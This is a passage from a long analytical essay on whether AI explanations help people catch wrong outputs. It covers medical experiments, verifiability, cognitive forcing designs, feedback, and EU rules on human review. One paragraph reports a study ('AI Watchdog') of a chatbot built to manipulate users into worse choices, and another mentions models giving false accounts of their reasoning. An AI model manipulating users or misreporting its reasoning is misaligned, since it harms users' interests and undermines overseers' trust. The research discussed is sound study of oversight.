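About 70% of people's unaided answers were right, so a wrong verdict could spoil far more answers than a right one could correct. The larger effect of wrong verdicts (21.1 points, against 13.4) therefore doesn't show that people were more easily led into errors than out of them. If unaided accuracy was about the same on both kinds of photograph, people with written explanations corrected about 45% of their wrong answers when the verdict was right (13.4 out of 30) and spoiled about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong (21.1 out of 70). They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not nearly enough.

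The overall accuracy figures also don't show which mistakes people stopped making. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by a negligible 0.5 on melanomas. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but hardly helped people find cancers. Missing a melanoma is the more serious mistake because it can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads only to a doctor's visit.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained over 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, and written explanations made them more confident in their wrong answers. One explanation supported a false verdict of melanoma on the grounds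 that the two halves of a mole did not match. The mole was irregular, but harmless. A dermatologist would know that a mole can be both, but a lay person who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would find the argument convincing.

### Primary care physicians with a harder task

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it anywhere in their list in 16.1%. With the AI's help, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%.

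For the first diagnosis, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, by about 21 with each type of visual explanation, such as heat maps, and by 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true on average, but the 8-point difference between the prediction alone and a written explanation could easily be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to its errors because they relied on their own expertise. The data are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, whereas the lay people were right about 70% of the time. Also, a physician who switches from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice,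 but her score stays the same. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers, as in the experiment with moles.

The physicians also ignored much good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they would have done far better by always putting its diagnosis first. Many seem to have listed it second or third, which is reasonable for a suggestion they couldn't check. But if they resisted wrong advice partly because they gave little weight to any advice, they may not have learned to tell good advice from bad.

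Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only in cases where the AI was right too. The comparison supports the idea that expertise protects against errors, but the measure doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from finding the same photographs difficult. Someone who ignored the AI, and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each of the two or three photographs the AI got wrong, would get none of them right about three times in four and would be counted as deferential.

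Written explanations raised the physicians' confidence the most of any display, by 3.5 points, but raised their accuracy the least. Even so, the explanations may have helped physicians judge how far to trust their own answers, rather than falsely reassuring them. Among physicians with written explanations, the more accurate ones tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49), while without AI there was almost no such relationship (0.08).

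### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A 2026 trial seems to contradict these results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description of the patient and one or two scans. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

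- A short answer gave one diagnosis, with no explanation or a very brief one.
- A ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each.
- A step-by-step explanation set out a chain of reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the short answers nor the lists significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

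Spitzer and colleagues discuss a flaw in the comparison. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. Some radiologists in the step-by-step group may therefore have done better because they had better advice, regardless of what they thought of the reasoning. One extra right answer in 20 could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points, but probably less, since some radiologists would have diagnosed that case correctly anyway.

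The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and each explanation was correct. Step-by-step explanations still raised the odds of a right answer by about 65% compared with short answers. For a radiologist with a 70% chance of being right, that would raise the chance to about 79%. The confidence interval is wide, and at its lower end the odds rise by only about 10%.

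Second, they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over short answers shrank to 4.4 points and was no longer significant. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them. The check therefore shows that radiologists did well with good advice in any form, but it doesn't show whether explanations helped them catch mistakes.

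Two further adjustments weakened the result. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over short answers fell just short of statistical significance. When they adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage was only 2.5 points. The second adjustment may overcorrect, because a step-by-step explanation is necessarily longer than a short answer. The step-by-step explanations probably helped, but by less than 7 points.

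### Whether the radiologists caught more errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help physicians "to identify and correct potential errors". Their figures support this only when reasons are compared with the ranked lists. This table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the same as its first choice when it gave a list. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

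| Form of advice | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw short answers. They were more accurate because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses. The difference was largest where GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but a faulty explanation. In those cases, 94% of radiologists followed the diagnosis after a step-by-step explanation, compared with 81% after a short answer. If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning, its faults should have made them hesitate. Each figure comes from only a few cases, but the pattern fits persuasion at least as well as careful checking.

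The result for lists is more surprising, because a list of possible diagnoses seems like the cautious choice. The FDA's conditions for exempting clinical software also favour lists over single recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists take five named options for a complete set and stop thinking of others. If this result holds up, regulators should not assume that physicians will exercise more independent judgement when they see several options.

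GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. As with the people judging used cars, explanations could have raised the radiologists' accuracy just by persuading them to accept the model's answers more often.

### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

One way to test whether the content of an explanation matters is to replace it with nonsense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and gives feature attributions for facts such as yesterday's blood glucose.

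Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, first chose doses for 40 cases without help. At least a week later they saw the same cases with the AI's dose, and after another gap they saw them with the dose and its attributions. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

| | Average error in insulin units | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
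| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and attributions | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from no AI to the full display was significant, but the part due to adding the attributions was not. Confidence rose significantly, including among senior clinicians, whose accuracy barely changed. Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, some of the improvement may have come from considering the same patients for a third time.

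For ten cases, He and colleagues then kept the AI's dose but shuffled the scores among the facts. Experts checked that none of the resulting reasons made medical sense, and nobody warned the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for junior clinicians, so the content of the explanations mattered. However, the benefit score combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the loss may be a drop in confidence, which would be a sensible reaction to such reasons.

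After doctors reviewed early versions of the genuine attributions in this study, the researchers added constraints that pushed the scores towards accepted medical knowledge. Such constraints make an explanation more plausible but can make it less faithful to the model. In one case, the original method gave a negative score to a combination of a lower insulin dose and rising glucose, and the constrained version gave it a positive one. The doctors were right that rising glucose should not lower the next dose. But if the model had in fact lowered the dose in response to rising glucose, the constrained score would have hidden a dangerous flaw that the original score exposed.

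### Physicians who had learned about AI

If explanations do not reliably expose a model's errors, a hospital might try training its physicians to expect errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those given error-free recommendations.

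The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by bad advice after training, and Sánchez reads it the same way. It does not show that training was useless, because it had no untrained group, which might have done worse. It also does not show that the language model was harmful overall, because errors were planted in half the cases and no group worked without AI.

### Reconciling the results

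The headline results differ partly because they use different comparisons. The 12.2 points in the radiology trial are a gain over working without AI, but the fairer comparison is with the AI output alone. The primary care physicians gained even more over working without AI, 17.7 points, when they saw written explanations, although these were the least useful display for physicians in that study.

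In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma) of 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. However, 20 of them did worse with explanations. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust.

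| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Change in accuracy from the output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, sound model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | About +2 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Written | +2.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Written | −8.1 points |
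| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Dermatologists | Features that dermatologists use | +2.8 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step | +7.2 points |

Only the results for dermatologists and radiologists are statistically significant. Most of the other results are compatible with the small average benefit Haag found across 33 studies.

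Expertise probably explains some of the variation, but clinicians also differ in expertise among themselves. An explanation can inform a reader only if she can check it. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can look at the mole and knows how much asymmetry matters. A primary care physician who can seldom name the disease in a photograph may be closer to a lay person in her ability to check the explanation. This would account for the significant gains among specialists, but it remains a conjecture, because the radiologists with step-by-step explanations caught no more errors than those with short answers. The mammogram experiment also shows that specialists can be badly misled in their own field.

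How the explanation was produced may also matter. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step to reach a diagnosis, so if the diagnosis was weak, there was some chance that the reasoning would be visibly weak too. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V was given a verdict to justify, and it could usually find something in the photograph to cite, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

The remaining possibility is chance. Each group in the radiology trial had 23 to 30 members, so a few unusually good radiologists could have raised a group's average by several points. Someone should repeat the trial using the same diagnoses in every group, so that only the explanations differ, and include enough wrong diagnoses to measure how often radiologists catch them.

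### From written cases to patients

All of these experiments used photographs, scans or written cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. This design isolates the effect of a display well, because every participant sees the same evidence and the researchers know the right answer. It also removes much of the information a physician would use to catch an error. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and could not ask how long the rash had been there or whether the patient had recently had a tick bite. Physicians in practice might therefore resist wrong advice better than these experiments suggest, or they might resist it less well because they are busier and nobody has asked them to concentrate on 20 cases in a row.

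The researchers also decided how often the AI was wrong. In the dermatology experiment with physicians, they selected photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the full set of test images, its balanced accuracy for the four main diseases was 48%. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. In a hospital with a much more accurate system, a physician might see one wrong output a week among hundreds of right ones. It is hard to stay alert for such rare errors, and an experiment with a dozen cases can't show how often she would miss them.

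A single-session experiment also can't show what happens over months. Clinicians may learn where a system goes wrong, or they may lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which physicians look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study's design can't establish that the AI caused the decline.

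Accuracy on written cases does not establish that patients benefit. Spitzer and colleagues did not measure the harm that a wrong diagnosis would do. The Swedish breast-screening trial followed real patients, but it compared screening with and without AI, not AI with and without explanations. To decide whether to show its physicians the reasons for a 30% chance of pneumonia, a hospital could switch the explanations on in some wards and off in others, then compare patient outcomes.

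## What helps a person catch a wrong output

The explanations in these experiments helped some people and misled others, but had little effect on average. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) suggests this is because an explanation improves a decision only when it helps the person verify the answer, which means checking the answer must take less effort than working it out. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes what the model did.

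### A maze, a birthplace and a prognosis

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a large maze. A person who wants to check this has to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the path. If the line does cross a wall, the drawn path is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

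Even a bad AI is useful when people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of images correctly and an AI that labels only 10% correctly. She can always tell whether the AI's label is right, so she accepts the correct ones and labels the other images herself. She gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

A cited source can work in the same way. Suppose an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so. A person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence, provided the source is reliable and the AI has not invented the quotation. But highlighting does not help with every question. An AI might call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. A person would have to read the whole review to find the mistake,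 and could then judge the review without the AI.

A medical prognosis is much harder to check. Suppose a model gives Alice, the patient with advanced cancer, a 70% chance of living six months with chemotherapy, and cites her blood tests and the size of her tumour. Her physician can confirm these facts, but not that they justify an estimate of 70%. Even waiting six months would not show whether the estimate was right, since a 70% chance is compatible with either outcome.

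Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with loans. Two applicants are identical on paper and receive the same AI forecast, but one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld would ask whether the AI was more likely than the bank's staff to be right, since it would be odd to say that the bank was right to rely on it for the first applicant but not the second. The bank needs a track record to make that comparison.

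A diagnosis is somewhere in between, because a scan or laboratory test can often confirm it. But reasons in favour of pneumonia do not show that it is more likely than heart failure. Fok and Weld's maze has a similar problem if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because a path to one exit does not show how far away the other two are. They expect people would need to see the shortest path to each.

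Fok and Weld support their thesis with 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They classified the explanation as making the answer checkable in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw just the AI's answers and confidence figures. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable, and they knew the results of the studies.

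The word "only" also makes the thesis too strong. Explanations improved decisions in Chan's second loan experiment, even though nobody could verify whether a borrower would repay.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an AI's answer even when they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is a choice, not an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often decide that accepting the AI's answer is good enough.

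In one study, people worked through mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path it drew crossed a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, seeing the path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes as well.

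Further experiments varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the size of the reward. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

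A simple formula expresses the idea. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error and allow the person to correct it, L the loss from a wrong decision, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

q × d × L > k

Suppose a loan officer needs 300 minutes to sort out a wrong decision, and a six-minute check catches half of all errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 minutes, more than the six it takes, so she should check. If only 2% are wrong, a check saves an average of 3 minutes, so she has good reason to stop checking. Improving the system can therefore make its remaining errors more likely to go uncaught.

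The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. In the maze experiments, the person who did the checking also received the bonus. But an applicant who is wrongly refused might lose a house, with no consequence for the officer. A bank can't assume its staff will check carefully on an applicant's behalf unless it gives them time to do so and judges them by the result.

### Answers that come with a proof

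Mathematics offers the extreme case of an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A mathematician states a theorem in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, and an AI supplies a proof in the same language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

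People need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely and which they can compare with independently written checkers. They don't need to know how the AI found the proof, so it doesn't matter that the AI may have failed a million times first or may give a false account of its reasoning. An entirely opaque system can therefore produce a result that deserves more confidence than most proofs that people have checked by hand.

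A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose a hospital wants proof that the software in a drug pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in an hour. A programmer writes the requirement as "no single dose exceeds 10 milligrams". The AI correctly proves this and the kernel accepts the proof, but the pump could still deliver 10 milligrams every minute. Somebody who understands both the formal language and the purpose of the requirement must read the statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them is far less work than checking everything.

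Even the right theorem would cover only the software. It would not show that the pump's motor works or that 10 milligrams is a safe dose for a particular patient.

Most consequential decisions have no such certificate, because they depend on facts that nobody can derive from axioms. A doctor can't deduce from a patient's record that she has pneumonia, since other diseases could produce the same record. Nobody can prove that a loan applicant will repay, because it hasn't happened yet. Whether six more months of life are worth severe side effects depends on what the patient values, and she may never have put that into words, let alone into a formal language.

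Parts of a decision can still be checkable. If the law grants a benefit to anyone over 65 with an income below a certain limit, a program can verify that the conclusion follows from the recorded age and income. An official then only has to check that the age and income are correct. Separating out such parts can leave more time for the parts that need judgement.

### Making people think first

When there is no quick way to check an answer, a designer can try to make people think harder before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that require physicians to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

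In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they clicked a button to see it, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

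| | Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that force thought | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The designs more than tripled the share of errors that people corrected. But people who never saw the AI did much better on the same meals, so the designs recovered less than half of the performance lost to the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer stating one's own judgement first over waiting.

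Overall accuracy was almost the same as with immediate explanations, because people also rejected more good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 points when it was wrong. At these rates, forcing people to think improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate system, a hospital would need another reason to do it, such as that accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

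Forcing designs also use up time and goodwill. A physician who sees 40 outputs in a shift would spend 20 minutes waiting if each came with a 30-second delay. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions from a law school entrance test, saw GPT-4o's advice, and could then change their answers. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Committing to an answer first evidently leaves plenty of room for error, since everyone in this experiment did so. Some participants saw a warning to verify the advice, highlighting on uncertain words, or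 reasoning without the final answer. None of these significantly changed accuracy.

Demanding more effort can cancel the benefit of a simpler measure. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into choosing a worse hotel. People without protection followed 71.7% of its recommendations, while those who saw a warning beside the manipulative message followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a reply to the warning did not do detectably better than those without protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing people to think failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

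Another way to make people think is to leave gaps in an explanation for them to fill. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried this with people who were looking for the shortest route through a network or correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. Fok and Weld would expect full explanations to help more here, because people can check much of this work themselves.

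*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The interventions they tested, including explanations and forcing designs, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the studies, so it remains uncertain how a physician would respond.

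*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. If the machine suggests pneumonia but a physician suspects a blood clot, she won't learn how the two compare by spending more time on the case for pneumonia. One response is to show the evidence for and against each option, similar to the two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested.

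Another way to help people catch wrong outputs is to explain why the AI prefers its answer to the one a person would probably give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 people who were choosing exercises for others. People who received these explanations became better at choosing without the AI than those who received ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate when using it. A person who knows the subject better should be better at noticing when the AI is wrong, though the experiment measured only short-term effects.

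### Showing the evidence beside the verdict

Designers can also make an answer easier to check by showing the underlying evidence on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent on building it. The AI called this false, with 31% certainty. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then either used the verdict or asked for more research. One of the windmill documents showed that the claim distorted a quotation. In the original quotation, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

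People used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to a useful degree. Two-thirds of the participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Neither kind significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

Participants evidently read the evidence, since about 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. This fits the idea that people check when checking is easy, although the experiments differed in other ways. Written explanations partly replaced the reading. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with a little over half the time for those who had one.

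The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Asking for more research is also easier than finding the right answer. And evidence can mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

For the breathless patient, the hospital could show the X-ray, its date and the latest blood results beside the 30% figure, so that the physician could spot an outdated input. She still could not verify the figure itself. She would also need easy access to the rest of the record, because if the system chose which results to display, it might leave out the one that mattered.

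### Learning from outcomes

A person who finds out what happened after each decision can learn when to trust a system, even if she can't check any single output. Most experiments give participants no chance to learn this way.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard. If a physician alone is right 60% of the time, an AI alone 75%, and the two together 70%, the team falls short even though the AI raised the physician's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

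Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies. A typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, and only 10 of the studies gave participants the right answers along the way. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better or worse the human–AI teams did than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

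| What participants received | Number of results | Team compared with the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among the results with explanations, those with feedback were better by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

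This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the negative figure for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero in the table. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so these studies do not establish that such teams beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. No study assigned feedback at random, so the difference may come from the tasks or the people. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other features Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

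Other results suggest that adding explanations to feedback may not help. Three of the seven tasks that combined the two come from one study by Bansal and colleagues. According to Fok and Weld, the teams in that study did well with the AI's answers and confidence figures alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. In a study by Marusich and colleagues, participants received feedback, but explanations did not help them. Researchers should run an experiment that assigns both feedback and explanations at random and lasts long enough for people to learn.

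### Outcomes that come late or never

Berger and colleagues point out that feedback teaches people little when it is noisy or delayed. Emergency medicine has an advantage because a scan may confirm or rule out pneumonia within days. By then the physician has moved on to other patients, so the hospital would have to send her the result. Even so, she may see too few errors to learn from. If the model makes a serious mistake with one patient in 50 and she learns the outcome for 200 patients a year, she will see about four mistakes, probably of different kinds. The hospital could pool cases from all its physicians and tell them which kinds of patients the model tends to get wrong, though this may change when the model is updated.

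A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the people she refused would have. If she approves 80 of 100 applicants, and 12 of the 20 she refuses would have repaid, she will eventually hear about every default among the 80 but never about those 12 mistakes. She will therefore learn from experience to be more cautious, even if she was already too cautious. A parole board has the same problem, because a prisoner who stays in prison cannot show that he would have committed no crime outside.

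A lender can partly solve this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accepting the extra defaults in exchange for the information. A parole board could hardly release prisoners at random for the same purpose.

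## What the law requires of human review and of the reasons given

A lender or parole board may never learn which of its refusals were mistakes, but the person it refused sometimes knows a fact that would reveal one. To guard against such mistakes, some legal rules require a human to review the AI's output before a decision is made, and others entitle the affected person to an explanation of how the decision was made.

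### When a human signature makes a decision a human one

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

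Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every output. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

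A company can also say that somebody else makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

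The German court that heard the case saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as the automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU warned that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22, and noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", in passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

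An applicant may therefore have been subject to an automated decision even if a bank employee signed the refusal. It remains uncertain how strongly the bank must rely on the score for this to be the case. How often the employee agrees with the score doesn't show whether she exercised judgement. Suppose 1,000 applicants have poor scores and a loan officer refuses 980 of them. She may have copied the score, or she may have studied every file and found that the score was nearly always right. Her workload is better evidence. If she handles 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each on average.

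Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the physician who examines the breathless patient and treats the 30% as one piece of evidence among several. It might apply if her hospital gave antibiotics to everyone above 20% and she merely signed the order.

### Article 14 and its postponement

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

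None of these duties is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated that month.

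Systems already in use when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

The article's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be close to 60%.

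### Whether reviewers can do what the law expects

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe, which lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the human reviewers. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could review that case before the agency goes ahead.

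The experiments with clinicians mostly support Green's first point. Even very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, and planted errors still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training. Asking reviewers to remain aware of automation bias is therefore a weak remedy. The regulation that postponed Article 14 also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

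On a fair reading, Article 14 requires a system that people can effectively oversee, so a supplier whose display hides errors would break the law. But the article sets no test of effectiveness, and a supplier could claim to comply without measuring how many errors reviewers catch. A bank could measure this itself by mixing old cases with known wrong outputs into its reviewers' work and counting how many of those outputs they correct.

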